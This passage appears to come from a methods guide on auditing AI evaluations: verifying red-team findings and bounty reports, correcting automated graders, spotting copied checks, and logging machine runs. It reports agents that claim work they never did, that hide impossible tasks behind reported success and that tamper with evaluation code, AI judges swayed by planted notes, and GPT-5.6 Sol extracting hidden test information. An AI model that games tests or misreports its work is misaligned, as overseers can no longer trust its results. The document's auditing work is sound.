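Partial disagreement is even less suspicious. If a red-teamer reports eight failures in ten runs, the Wilson interval for the true failure rate is 49 to 94 percent, so a checker who sees five failures in ten has no reason to doubt the report.

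Honest red-teamers can also overstate a prompt's success rate by reporting their luckiest results. If a red-teamer runs 100 different prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a 20 percent chance of working on each run, about three of them will work at least five times. She may report those three as her best findings, but when the developer replays them, they will work about two times in ten. The developer should estimate the success rate from new runs only.

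Even if an attack reportedly worked in eight of ten attempts and then fails in all ten replays, this shows only that something was different the second time. Suppose red-teamers invented 20 of 1,000 findings, and the developer has since added a filter that stops a tenth of the genuine ones. All 20 invented findings will fail on replay, but so will 98 genuine ones, so about five out of six failed replays will involve an honest report.

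The developer can narrow down why a finding doesn't reproduce by keeping a copy of each version it gives to red-teamers and replaying findings on that copy. If it no longer has the old version, it can replay other, already confirmed findings from the same week. If those have stopped working too, the system has probably changed. It can also ask the red-teamer to repeat the failure while someone watches, since she may remember a step she left out of the report.

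### Searches that found nothing

If a red-teamer claims to have found no problems, the checker has nothing to replay. A developer who hopes to release the model may also be less inclined to check, because a clean result is good news.

If 300 independent attempts produce no failures, the failure rate for attempts of that kind is probably below about 1 percent, by the same calculation as for an audit that finds no fakes. If the red-teamer actually made only 150 of them, the limit rises to about 2 percent, and if she made none, her results put no limit on the failure rate.

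The limit applies only to attempts "of that kind". Someone who asks 300 versions of one question learns a lot about that question but very little about the rest of the subject, even if every attempt is genuine. The limit also doesn't apply to a more skilled attacker.

The simplest check is to compare the number of attempts a red-teamer reports with the server logs. If she reports 300 and the log shows 140, she needs to explain the difference. But she could write a short program that sends hundreds of meaningless messages to reach the number she reports, so someone also needs to read a random sample. If half the attempts are filler, there is only a 3 percent chance that a sample of five will contain none. If a tenth are filler, even a sample of 20 will contain none 12 percent of the time.

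Reading the log can also reveal failures that the red-teamer saw but didn't report. Such failures make a null result false, even though every attempt took place.

**Planted flaws** are the red-team equivalent of hidden test items. The developer deliberately adds a few weaknesses to the test version it gives red-teamers. For example, it could make the model reveal a harmless code word whenever someone asks about a certain fictional town. Before the red-teamers start, the developer has trusted testers search the system to learn how often an honest search finds each flaw.

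An honest red-teamer with a 60 percent chance of finding each flaw will miss any given flaw 40 percent of the time, but will miss all five in a set only about 1 percent of the time. Someone who never searched will miss all five unless a colleague tells her about them, so different people should get different flaws. The 1 percent figure assumes that the chance of finding each flaw is independent of the others, but an honest person with an unusual approach might miss all five for the same reason.

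A developer can also use planted flaws to estimate how thorough a whole team was. If the team finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, or 60 percent, and nine real ones, this suggests about 15 real flaws in total, assuming both kinds are equally hard to find. Real flaws are probably harder to find, so the true number is likely higher. The developer must remove the planted flaws before it releases the system.

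In **overlapping assignments**, two people test the same area without knowing about each other. Suppose one finds six failures in 300 attempts and the other reports none in 300. If they were equally good at finding failures, the first person would find all six only about 1.5 percent of the time. But red-teamers vary widely in skill. If the first person's attempts succeed 2 percent of the time and the second person's only 0.5 percent, an honest search of 300 attempts by the second person will find nothing 22 percent of the time.

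Overlap also helps estimate how many flaws nobody has found. If one person finds 12 flaws and another finds ten, with six in common, the second person found half of the first person's flaws. She probably found about half of all the flaws too, so there are about 20 in total, and the two have missed about four. This estimate is too low when easy flaws turn up in both searches or when one person copies the other. If the second person had copied all 12 of the first person's findings, the estimate of missed flaws would be zero.

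### What programmes ask for

The DEF CON participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaws they described weren't significant enough. Often a report showed that one prompt could produce a harmful answer, which was already known to be possible.

The judges therefore introduced two levels of payment: $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. The small payments kept people interested but also made it profitable to mass-produce prompts that got past the safeguards. By the end of the first day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for such prompts. One security engineer who had earned some of the $50 payments was frustrated when they stopped, then went on to produce more systematic evidence and earned $2,350 in total.

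CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an account by the winner of the prize for best single submission. For the harder level, participants had to collect hundreds of samples. OLMo's documentation claimed, for example, that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If it really refused only 90 percent, it would fail on average twice in 20 questions instead of once, which is too small a difference to disprove the claim. A tester would need about 150 questions for an 80 percent chance of showing that the claim was false.

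The winner had eight prompts that reliably made OLMo give false information about the law, and statistics on how often each one worked. The judges asked for 20 different prompts. Running one prompt hundreds of times shows precisely how often that prompt works, but it takes many prompts to show that the problem is general. The Allen Institute changed the documentation as a result.

Replay can't show whether an output counts as a failure. McGregor and colleagues found that the answer sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information, or on the law and customs of a particular country. The panel had to consult experts on some reports. It also began requiring submissions in English, because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean ones. If a developer can't judge a finding, it shouldn't record that finding as false.

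High rejection rates are normal in these events. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the previous year's challenge as more focused on prompt hacking that anyone could try. According to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, judges in that challenge accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions, or 42 percent, although the slides give 45. Nothing suggests that participants invented the rejected submissions.

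AI companies also pay outsiders for findings through bounty programmes. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers cases where someone else's text takes control of a user's AI agent, and the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50 percent of the time. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that any victim account must be a test account the researcher owns. This protects real users, but it gives the researcher control of both sides of the demonstration, so OpenAI's own replay of the attack is more important.

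The reliability of a 50 percent rule depends on the number of runs. If a checker requires five successes in ten runs, a finding that works 30 percent of the time will pass 15 percent of the time, and one that works exactly half the time will fail 38 percent of the time. If the checker requires 20 successes in 40 runs, the first finding will pass less than 1 percent of the time, but the second will fail 44 percent of the time, because a finding exactly at the threshold always has a nearly even chance of failing. Extra runs do help a finding just above the threshold. One that works 60 percent of the time will fail 17 percent of the time with ten runs and 7 percent with 40. The fairest approach is therefore to run borderline cases more often before rejecting them.

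Some bounty rules make findings much easier to replay. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five biology safety questions from a clean chat. A clean chat contains no earlier messages, so one prompt is enough to repeat the test. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) later made the programme ongoing, raised the reward to $50,000 and specified which model versions were in scope. Participants must keep their prompts and the model's answers secret. This secrecy is sensible for dangerous biology, but it prevents outsiders from checking how OpenAI decides which claims are genuine.

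### Invented reports of software flaws

Software projects have paid for security findings for much longer, and the curl project has published unusually detailed figures. It ran a bounty from April 2019 to January 2026, mostly through HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports. The table combines figures from Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, his earlier posts, and his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

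| Period | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| First five and a half years of the bounty | 477 in total | 15.4% |
| 2025 | About two a week by July | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026, after the bounty ended | About double the 2025 rate | 15 to 16% |

In 2025, the project received many AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg estimated in July that about 20 percent of the year's submissions were "AI slop" and that only about 5 percent had identified genuine security flaws. So most of the rejected reports weren't obvious inventions, although he suspected that AI had misled some of those reporters too.

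Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. If three people spend an hour on every report, a project spends about 20 hours per real flaw when 15.4 percent of reports are confirmed, and 60 hours when 5 percent are. Many of curl's reviewers were volunteers who might have had only three hours a week for the project. Convincing but false reports wasted the most time, because reviewers could dismiss the obviously bad ones in minutes.

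Stenberg wrote that many of the reporters thought they were helping. They seem to have believed what the AI told them, which would make them careless but not dishonest. But a reporter who says she tested a flaw when she didn't has falsified the report, whether or not AI wrote it. So projects should ask reporters what they ran and what they saw, as well as what they think is wrong.

Most of curl's countermeasures failed. Brockmeier reports that the project added a form for reporters to disclose AI use, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. HackerOne lowers people's reputation scores when a project rejects their reports, but this hardly affects someone with a new account. McGregor and colleagues also recommend a reputation system for AI findings. Curl's experience suggests that such a system will help only if new accounts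 are hard to get or start with limited access.

Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty payments to remove the incentive for "made up lies". The project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

The invented reports disappeared, but probably not mainly because the bounty ended. In early February, Stenberg said that, based on the first data, ending it might not make much difference. The improvement came later, and he attributed it mainly to better AI tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Maintainers of several other projects reported the same trend. Money alone doesn't explain the original surge either. Reports didn't rise comparably at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Node, while one person at Stenberg's talk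 said that they had risen 600 percent at a project with no bounty.

By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's figures, quoted in Willison (2026). Almost all of the reports involved AI and most were good, so the project's problem was now too many real findings rather than invented ones.

In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, an automated service, sent curl 45 claimed security flaws. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Although only 11 percent of the claims were confirmed as security flaws, 91 percent identified something that needed fixing. A programme that records only "accepted" or "rejected" can't distinguish reports like these from fabricated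 ones. It should record separately whether the behaviour was real, whether it was serious, and whether there is any evidence that the reporter made it up.

### Genuine duplicates

Stenberg also noticed that curl was now receiving duplicate reports with far more matching detail than people would produce on their own. If two reporters use similar AI tools on the same code, both may find the same real flaw and submit nearly identical explanations. A text search would flag the second report as a copy even if its author had never seen the first.

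Red-teamers who use the same AI tools to search for failures are likely to report similar findings even without copying each other. To check for copying, the developer can look at whether the second red-teamer had access to the first report and whether her logged attempts lead up to the finding. If she tried several things that didn't work before reaching it, she probably found it herself. A log in which the finished prompt appears on the first attempt is more suspicious, but she may have developed the prompt on another system.

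Matching reports from the same tool aren't independent confirmation because they could share the same mistake, so someone still has to replay the finding. But if the flaw is real and several people found it in the same week, it is probably easy to find, which gives the developer more reason to fix it quickly.

Publishing reports makes it harder to tell who found a flaw independently. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws publicly so that more people can help assess and fix them. Anyone who later reports the same flaw could have read about it first.

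### What bounties reward

Many programmes pay only the first person to report a problem. This removes most of the profit from copying, but it rewards people for submitting a finding before they have checked it properly. The second person to find the problem gets nothing, even if they did as much honest work, which gives them a reason to disguise it as something new. Red-teamers may also stop sharing what they learn.

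*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the 2025 AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which had a $171,800 prize fund and rewarded the total number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a system. Prizes for quantity, like flat payments per prompt, reward variations on one attack, and prizes for speed discourage careful testing. The British and American governments' AI safety institutes coordinated the judging, so contestants didn't decide for themselves what counted as a success.

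A programme can discourage bad reports by charging a deposit, which it keeps if it rejects the report. Suppose someone can get an AI model to write a report for free, and the report has a 5 percent chance of earning $500. Each report is worth $25 on average, so she should send as many as she can. With a $30 deposit, she would lose an average of $3.50 per report. A researcher who was 80 percent sure of her finding would still expect to make $394.

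Stenberg rejected a submission fee for curl because international payments and disputes would create more work, and because a fee would deter some people with real findings. A deposit would be hardest on red-teamers in poorer countries. A company with a payments department could handle the administration more easily than a volunteer project, but it would still need to return deposits for honest findings that proved minor.

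Contests can deduct points instead of money. DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran a competition for automated security systems in which each submission's score reflected how much of a developer's time it would save, or waste if it was wrong. *SoK* (2026) explains that a correction to the code therefore earned more than proof that a flaw existed. The competition also rewarded speed, giving full points for immediate submissions and half for last-minute ones.

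*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) points out that larger prizes make cheating more tempting. It describes RitzSec, an online hacking contest that allowed limited use of AI but banned about 100 teams after the event for solving challenges entirely with AI, which broke its rules. Checking after the event works best if the organisers haven't paid anyone yet. A developer could likewise hold back large rewards until it has examined the logs and replayed the findings.

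Bounties usually pay nothing for a search that finds no failures, so red-teamers have little reason to invent one, but also little reason to carry one out or document it. Paying for each attempt would make inventing attempts profitable. A developer that wants reliable null results could pay for time spent on a logged system and check a random sample of the attempts. It could also pay people to replay other red-teamers' findings. The fee should be the same whether or not the failure recurs, so that nobody earns more by confirming a failure they never saw.

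## Audits when part of the evaluation is automated

An automated grader is an AI model or program that scores outputs in place of a person. It can score thousands of answers in the time a person takes to score a few. But people usually still approve the scores, check some of them or report the results, and they can fake that work. The table shows four common ways of dividing the work between people and the grader.

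| Arrangement | What someone could fabricate | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model proposes a label and a person approves it | The approval, by accepting labels without reading the items | A second person who rates the same items without seeing the proposals |
| An automated grader scores everything and people check a sample | The check, by copying the grader's score | A developer that hides the grader's scores from some checkers |
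| People grade and an AI model audits them | The judgement, by getting it from a model similar to the auditor | A person who re-rates a random sample |
| AI agents run the tests and people report the results | The runs, by inventing some, repeating one or leaving out the bad ones | Anyone with logs that neither the person nor the agent can edit |

Copied checks do more damage than careless approvals, because developers rely on them to find out how often the grader is wrong.

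### Correcting a grader with human checks

Suppose an automated grader passes 70 percent of 10,000 outputs, but only 60 percent deserve to pass. The developer doesn't know the true rate, so it asks people to score a random sample, drawn in the same way as for a random audit. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, it then calculates:

corrected rate = grader's average + average of (human score − grader's score)

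If the grader wrongly passes 12 of every 100 outputs and wrongly fails two, it overstates the pass rate by 10 percentage points. A pass rate of 70 percent from the grader becomes 60 percent after correction.

Now suppose 40 percent of the human checks copy the grader. Those checks show no difference, so the average difference shrinks to −6 points and the corrected rate is 64 percent.

| | All checks are genuine | 40% copy the grader | All copy the grader |
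|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | −10 points | −6 points | 0 |
| Corrected pass rate | 60% | 64% | 70% |
| Agreement with the grader | 86% | 92% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Margin of error with 400 checks | ±3.5 points | ±2.8 points | 0 |

The copying makes the estimate less accurate but raises the agreement and narrows the margin of error, so the developer would be more confident in the wrong figure. With 40 percent copied, the 95 percent range is about 61 to 67 percent, which excludes the true rate.

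In general, if people copy the grader's answer on a random share *c* of the checks, the corrected figure keeps a share *c* of the grader's error. More of the error remains if they copy mainly on hard items, where the grader makes most of its mistakes. If all its mistakes were on copied items, the correction would be zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the correction gives the right answer on average for any number of graded outputs and human checks. But the proof assumes the human scores are correct, so it doesn't cover copied scores.

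Researchers now use the method in model evaluation. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to rankings, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package for using it to compare models or prompts. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each model or prompt and applying the correction however well the grader agrees with people. In one of his simulations, using the raw scores from a grader with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false finding about 37 percent of the time, compared with the intended 5 percent.

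Arawjo also gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth. With *n* human checks, *N* graded outputs, and ρ as the correlation between the human and automated scores, it is:

*N*ₑ = *n* / [1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

In the example above, 400 genuine checks are worth about 780 human labels. If evaluators copy the grader on 40 percent of the checks, the correlation between their labels and the grader's rises, and the 400 checks appear to be worth about 1,120 labels.

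Perfect agreement is a particular problem because it makes both the correction and its margin of error zero. Arawjo writes that 100 percent agreement on 30 items "raises more questions than it answers". He suggests adding two artificial disagreements for each model or prompt, one in each direction. This restores some uncertainty, but if people copied every check, the estimate would still be 70 percent.

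Copying the AI judge's scores can also hide a difference between two systems. Arawjo constructs an example in which new writing instructions improve a chatbot's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge gives longer answers higher scores and the new answers are shorter. In the judge's raw scores, the new version is 0.08 points behind. After 15 human checks on each version, the corrected estimate puts it 1.43 points ahead. If 40 percent of those checks had been copied from the judge, the expected lead would have been about 0.8 points.

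The developer needs separate human checks for each model because an automated grader can inflate scores for one model more than for another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored a sample of work without seeing an AI judge's scores. The judge's scores were 0.33 points higher than theirs for work produced with GPT models, but only 0.16 points higher for work produced with Claude models. Correcting for this difference reduces the gap between the GPT and Claude scores from 0.29 points to 0.12.

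Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's error rates on one model's answers can be badly wrong for another's. He measures a judge's quality by the share of right answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In his case study, using the judge's error rates on one model to correct the other's scores produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Anyone who reuses old checks this way and reports them as new has also reported an unrepeated result.

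### Hiding the AI's answer

To look for rubber-stamping, which is approving work without checking it, the developer can hide the AI's answer on a random share of the items. If people agree with the AI on a share *aᵥ* of items when its answer is visible and *aₕ* when it is hidden, the share of visible answers they copied is roughly:

*c* = (*aᵥ* − *aₕ*) / (1 − *aₕ*)

In the example, agreement is 86 percent when the grader's score is hidden and 91.6 percent when it is visible, so *c*, the copied share, is 5.6/14, or 40 percent. Estimating *c* precisely takes a lot of data. Even with 400 checks of each kind, it could be anywhere from about 9 to 71 percent.

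The baseline for agreement between a person and an AI judge has to come from the same task. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test in which two people and an AI judge each assessed 60 cases without seeing the system's automated verdict. The AI judge agreed with one person on 80 percent of cases (kappa 0.44) and with the other on 73 percent (kappa only 0.15). A developer who expected 86 percent agreement would have misjudged both people.

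A bigger problem is that honest people also follow AI suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to label quotes from community discussions by theme. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without AI suggestions, these majority labels included 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the screen displayed them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the increase.

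The people who saw suggestions were probably reading the quotes and finding the suggestions plausible, although the formula, applied loosely to these figures, would suggest that they copied 68 to 78 percent of the labels. They took longer over each quote than people who saw no suggestions, partly because they had an extra question to answer, and they did no worse on questions testing whether they understood the task.

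The effect on the model's measured quality was still large. Schroeder and his co-authors used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model applies wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had.

If evaluators answer differently when they can see the AI grader's score, the difference measures the AI's influence, whatever the cause, and doesn't prove that anyone skipped the work. The simplest remedy is to hide the score from everyone whose checks the developer will use in the correction. This still fails if people secretly run the items through a similar model.

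### Planting errors and comparing override rates

The developer can also plant known mistakes in the AI's suggestions as hidden test items. An evaluator who approves everything will approve those too. Honest evaluators also miss some planted mistakes, so the developer needs to know how many they miss to interpret the results.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on 2,784 crowd workers, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers thought an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted several kinds of error.

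| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A number that broke the task's rules on what to count | 31% |

If an honest reviewer catches 82 percent of mistyped numbers, she will miss five in a row only about once in 5,000 times. But if catching the errors requires understanding the rules, she will miss all five about 16 percent of the time. A developer should therefore use obvious errors to look for rubber-stamping and subtle ones to find out what its review process misses.

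Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to supply the correct number whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers rejected fewer suggestions, much as survey interviewers enter "no" to avoid follow-up questions. They missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 percent versus 66). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.

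Other results from the experiment are reasons to avoid quick accusations. People who had expressed favourable views of AI a week earlier missed more errors than sceptics did, so someone who misses a planted error may have trusted the AI too much. Time spent was also a poor indicator of whether an individual answer was right, since people averaged 55 seconds on both right and wrong answers.

**Override rates**, the share of the AI's answers that each reviewer changes, take no extra work to collect. In the pass-or-fail example, an honest checker should overturn 14 percent of the grader's scores. The chance that she would overturn none of 50 is about 1 in 1,900, so a checker who never disagrees is worth investigating. Partial copying is much harder to detect. Someone who copies 40 percent of the scores would overturn four or fewer of the 50 about 59 percent of the time, but an honest checker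 would also do so 15 percent of the time.

As with metadata, the comparison is fair only if the system assigns items at random. An evaluator who cheats could overturn 14 percent of the scores at random to look normal, but she would then catch only about 14 percent of the planted errors, so using both tests together makes this trick much less useful.

### AI as the auditor

The main advantages of an AI auditor are cost and coverage. Suppose re-rating an item costs $4 with a person and two cents with an AI model. For $200, a developer can get 50 human re-ratings or have the model check all 10,000 ratings. If 2 percent of the ratings are fabricated, the 50 human checks have only a 64 percent chance of including at least one fake.

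An AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the AI tools that dishonest evaluators use. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, labels from GPT-4 and Llama, a model from a different company, matched each other with an F1 of 0.62. Neither model scored above 0.47 against labels from people who worked without suggestions.

In the earlier example of estimating AI use, honest evaluators matched a model on 72 percent of items, and people who submitted its answers matched it on 90 percent. An automated auditor that used the same model and flagged every disagreement would check every item, but it would flag 28 percent of the honest ratings and only 10 percent of the AI-generated ones, so most of its flags would fall on the wrong people. Zhang and colleagues' score avoids this by measuring what two people's ratings have in common beyond the model's answers.

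AI judges may also favor AI-written text. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an AI judge gave them a usefulness rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490, on a scale like chess ratings. For *LLM-REVal* (2025), human judges compared 15 pairs of research papers in which AI reviewers had scored the AI-written paper much higher. The human judges preferred the human-written paper in 57 percent of cases and the AI-written one in 33 percent. The researchers had picked the most extreme pairs, so these figures don't show how often AI reviewers get it wrong. But the results suggest that an AI auditor might prefer an evaluator's AI-written comments to a colleague's honest ones.

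AI auditors are also easy to influence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four AI judges that could run code, query databases and open files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40 percent of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and task.

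In 67 to 75 percent of these reversals by the study's two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its written reasoning, and then gave the note's verdict instead. More investigation didn't help, as the judges changed more verdicts in runs where they took more steps. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still marked the task as failed.

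This bias matters for both random and focused audits. If the auditor sees the evaluator's rating first, it may agree with it. If it is told that the evaluator is under suspicion, it may find fault with honest work. On four of the five sets of tasks, false notes that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than false notes that it had succeeded. Asking a judge to check for a problem had much less effect than asserting that the problem was there. The developer should therefore hide the rating and the reason for the audit from the auditor, and ask it neutral questions. The simple fixes Brown and colleagues tried reduced the bias but did not remove it.

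An AI auditor is most useful when it finds something a person can quickly confirm, such as a comment that criticises a table the answer doesn't contain. As with any focused audit, the developer still needs some random human checks to estimate how much work is fabricated. The developer can then use those checks to correct the auditor's total, in the same way as a grader's pass rate.

### What an equivalence test establishes

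Some researchers have tried to test whether an AI model can take a human evaluator's place. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, measure how much a group's agreement changes when a model replaces one of its members:

1. They calculate the agreement measure Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people who labelled the same items.
2. They replace each person in turn with the AI model and calculate alpha again.
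3. They repeat this on hundreds of random samples of the items.
4. They test whether the average change in alpha is smaller than a margin based on the difference between two groups of people.

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference, so a small study can easily fail to find one. An equivalence test assumes the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule this out.

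The researchers tried GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, on film ratings and on judgements of whether political statements were true.

| | Film ratings | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the AI model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Result for the AI model | Passed (*p* = 0.004) | Failed (*p* = 0.155) |

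Passing the test shows that swapping the model into this group hardly changes the group's overall agreement. It doesn't show that the model's labels are correct, or even that they resemble human labels. The people in both groups barely agreed with each other, so the test was easy to pass. Failing shows only that the data couldn't rule out a difference larger than the margin, not that the model differs from people.

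The measure also becomes less sensitive in larger groups. The group for the political statements had 43 people, and replacing one of them with random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, well inside the average margin. The test also seems to treat the number of random samples as its sample size. If so, drawing more samples can lower the *p*-value without any new human labels. The *p*-values for the film ratings did tend to fall as the number of samples increased.

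A pass makes an auditor's job harder, because someone who submitted the model's labels probably wouldn't stand out in a comparison of overall agreement. She might stand out in other ways. On the political statements, the model stayed near the middle of the scale and avoided calling anything simply true or false, which would show up in the distribution of answers.

He and colleagues tested only one model, and they expect the results to depend on the model and its instructions. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* uses a different test of whether models can replace people and covers six models and four prompting methods. A developer would need to repeat either test for its own task and grader, using labels that it knows people produced without AI.

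### Machine runs that never happened

When software runs the tests, repeating one is easy, but people can still report repetitions that didn't take place, on purpose or by accident. For example, evaluation software may save a model's answers to avoid paying for the same request twice. If a tester asks for five runs with this feature on, the software may run the test once and return four copies of that result.

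| What the report claims | What may have happened | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent runs | The software returned saved answers for four of them | One set of requests to the model |
| Five random samples of the model's behaviour | Every run used the same seed, the number that determines the random choices | The same seed in every run, and usually the same answers |
| The average of five runs | The tester ran the test 20 times and kept the best five | Twenty runs on the server |
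| A new test after a change to the model | The tester put a new date on the old results | No requests after the change |

Suppose an agent completes a task half the time, and the tester reports that it succeeded in five runs out of five. Five real runs would all succeed one time in 32, but a single run reported as five would show five successes half the time.

Keeping only the best runs also inflates the result, even though each run is genuine. If a model's true score is 60 and its scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the highest score from 20 runs will average about 65.6. The average of the best five will be about 63.6, which is nearly as misleading as the 64 percent pass rate that came from copied checks.

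Identical answers don't prove that someone reused a run. Many testers set a model to always choose the most likely next word, so real repetitions may match exactly. A fixed seed is also good practice for letting others reproduce a result, but it becomes a problem when the report presents the runs as independent.

To distinguish these cases, the log should give each run a number as soon as it starts and record the model version, the seed, the settings, whether each answer came from storage, and how the run ended. As with red-team logs, the tester shouldn't be able to edit it. The model provider's billing records provide a second check, because 20 runs should use about 20 times as much text as one. The tester should have to explain any gaps in the run numbers, which may have innocent causes such as a crash.

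There is no settled standard for auditing partly automated evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, said that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were only beginning to emerge.

### Agents that report work they didn't do

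An honest person can still report invented results, because AI agents often summarise their own work and the summary can be false. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites several examples from AI systems that carry out research. In MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of such systems, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80 percent of the cases the researchers inspected. Another group recorded 114 integrity failures, mostly involving work that agents claimed but never did, or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

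Similar problems occur in ordinary programming. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up 22.58 percent of the episodes of misbehaviour. This figure doesn't measure how many sessions contained a false report. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers made tasks impossible, for example by removing files, and found that agents concealed the problem and reported success.

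*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. These cases help show what agents misreport, but they exclude every false claim that nobody challenged. An agent's admission is also weak evidence without a log because, as Brown and colleagues point out, models tend to give in to confident challengers.

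*Beyond fabrication* cautions that most of the evidence that agents' reports are unreliable comes from expert reviewers or a single AI judge, and that few studies have tested how accurate those verdicts are. The 80 percent figure comes from the cases one team inspected and is not a general rate for AI agents.

An auditor can check an agent's report without settling the hard question of whether an agent can "knowingly" misreport anything, as the definition of falsification requires. If an agent reports that 40 tests passed, the log of its commands should show 40 tests running and their results. A person who certifies that she checked the log when she only read the agent's summary has falsified the record herself. The agent must not be able to change the log, since *Beyond fabrication* cites research in which agents tampered with evaluation code when they had the chance.

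### When the runs are real but invalid

Even with complete logs, a tester has to decide what to do with runs that broke the rules. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In some runs it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests, and in another task it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

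| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those runs as failures also has a drawback, because the model might have completed some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut.

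METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measure of the model's abilities. A less open tester could have reported only the figure that suited them, without fabricating any runs. To prevent this, a developer can require testers to choose a rule for handling invalid runs before they see any scores, and to report how many runs the rule affected and what the result would have been under the alternative rules.

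## From suspicion to a decision

Random audits, metadata and statistical screens flag people and data, and the developer then has to decide what to do about both. DeMatteis and colleagues warn that screening methods can't confirm falsification.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a developer screens 10,000 evaluators, of whom 2 percent fabricate ratings. The screen flags 90 percent of the fabricators (180 people) and 5 percent of the honest evaluators (490 people). Only 27 percent of those flagged are fabricators, so suspending them all would punish almost three honest evaluators for every fabricator.

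The developer can then look for a second kind of evidence. Suppose it gives everyone it flagged a set of hidden test items, which 80 percent of fabricators and 10 percent of honest evaluators fail. The table shows how much this helps, depending on whether the original flag and the hidden-item result have a common cause.

| | Fabricators | Honest evaluators | Share who are fabricators |
|---|---|---|---|
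| Everyone | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Flagged by the first screen | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Flagged twice, unrelated causes | 144 | 49 | 75% |
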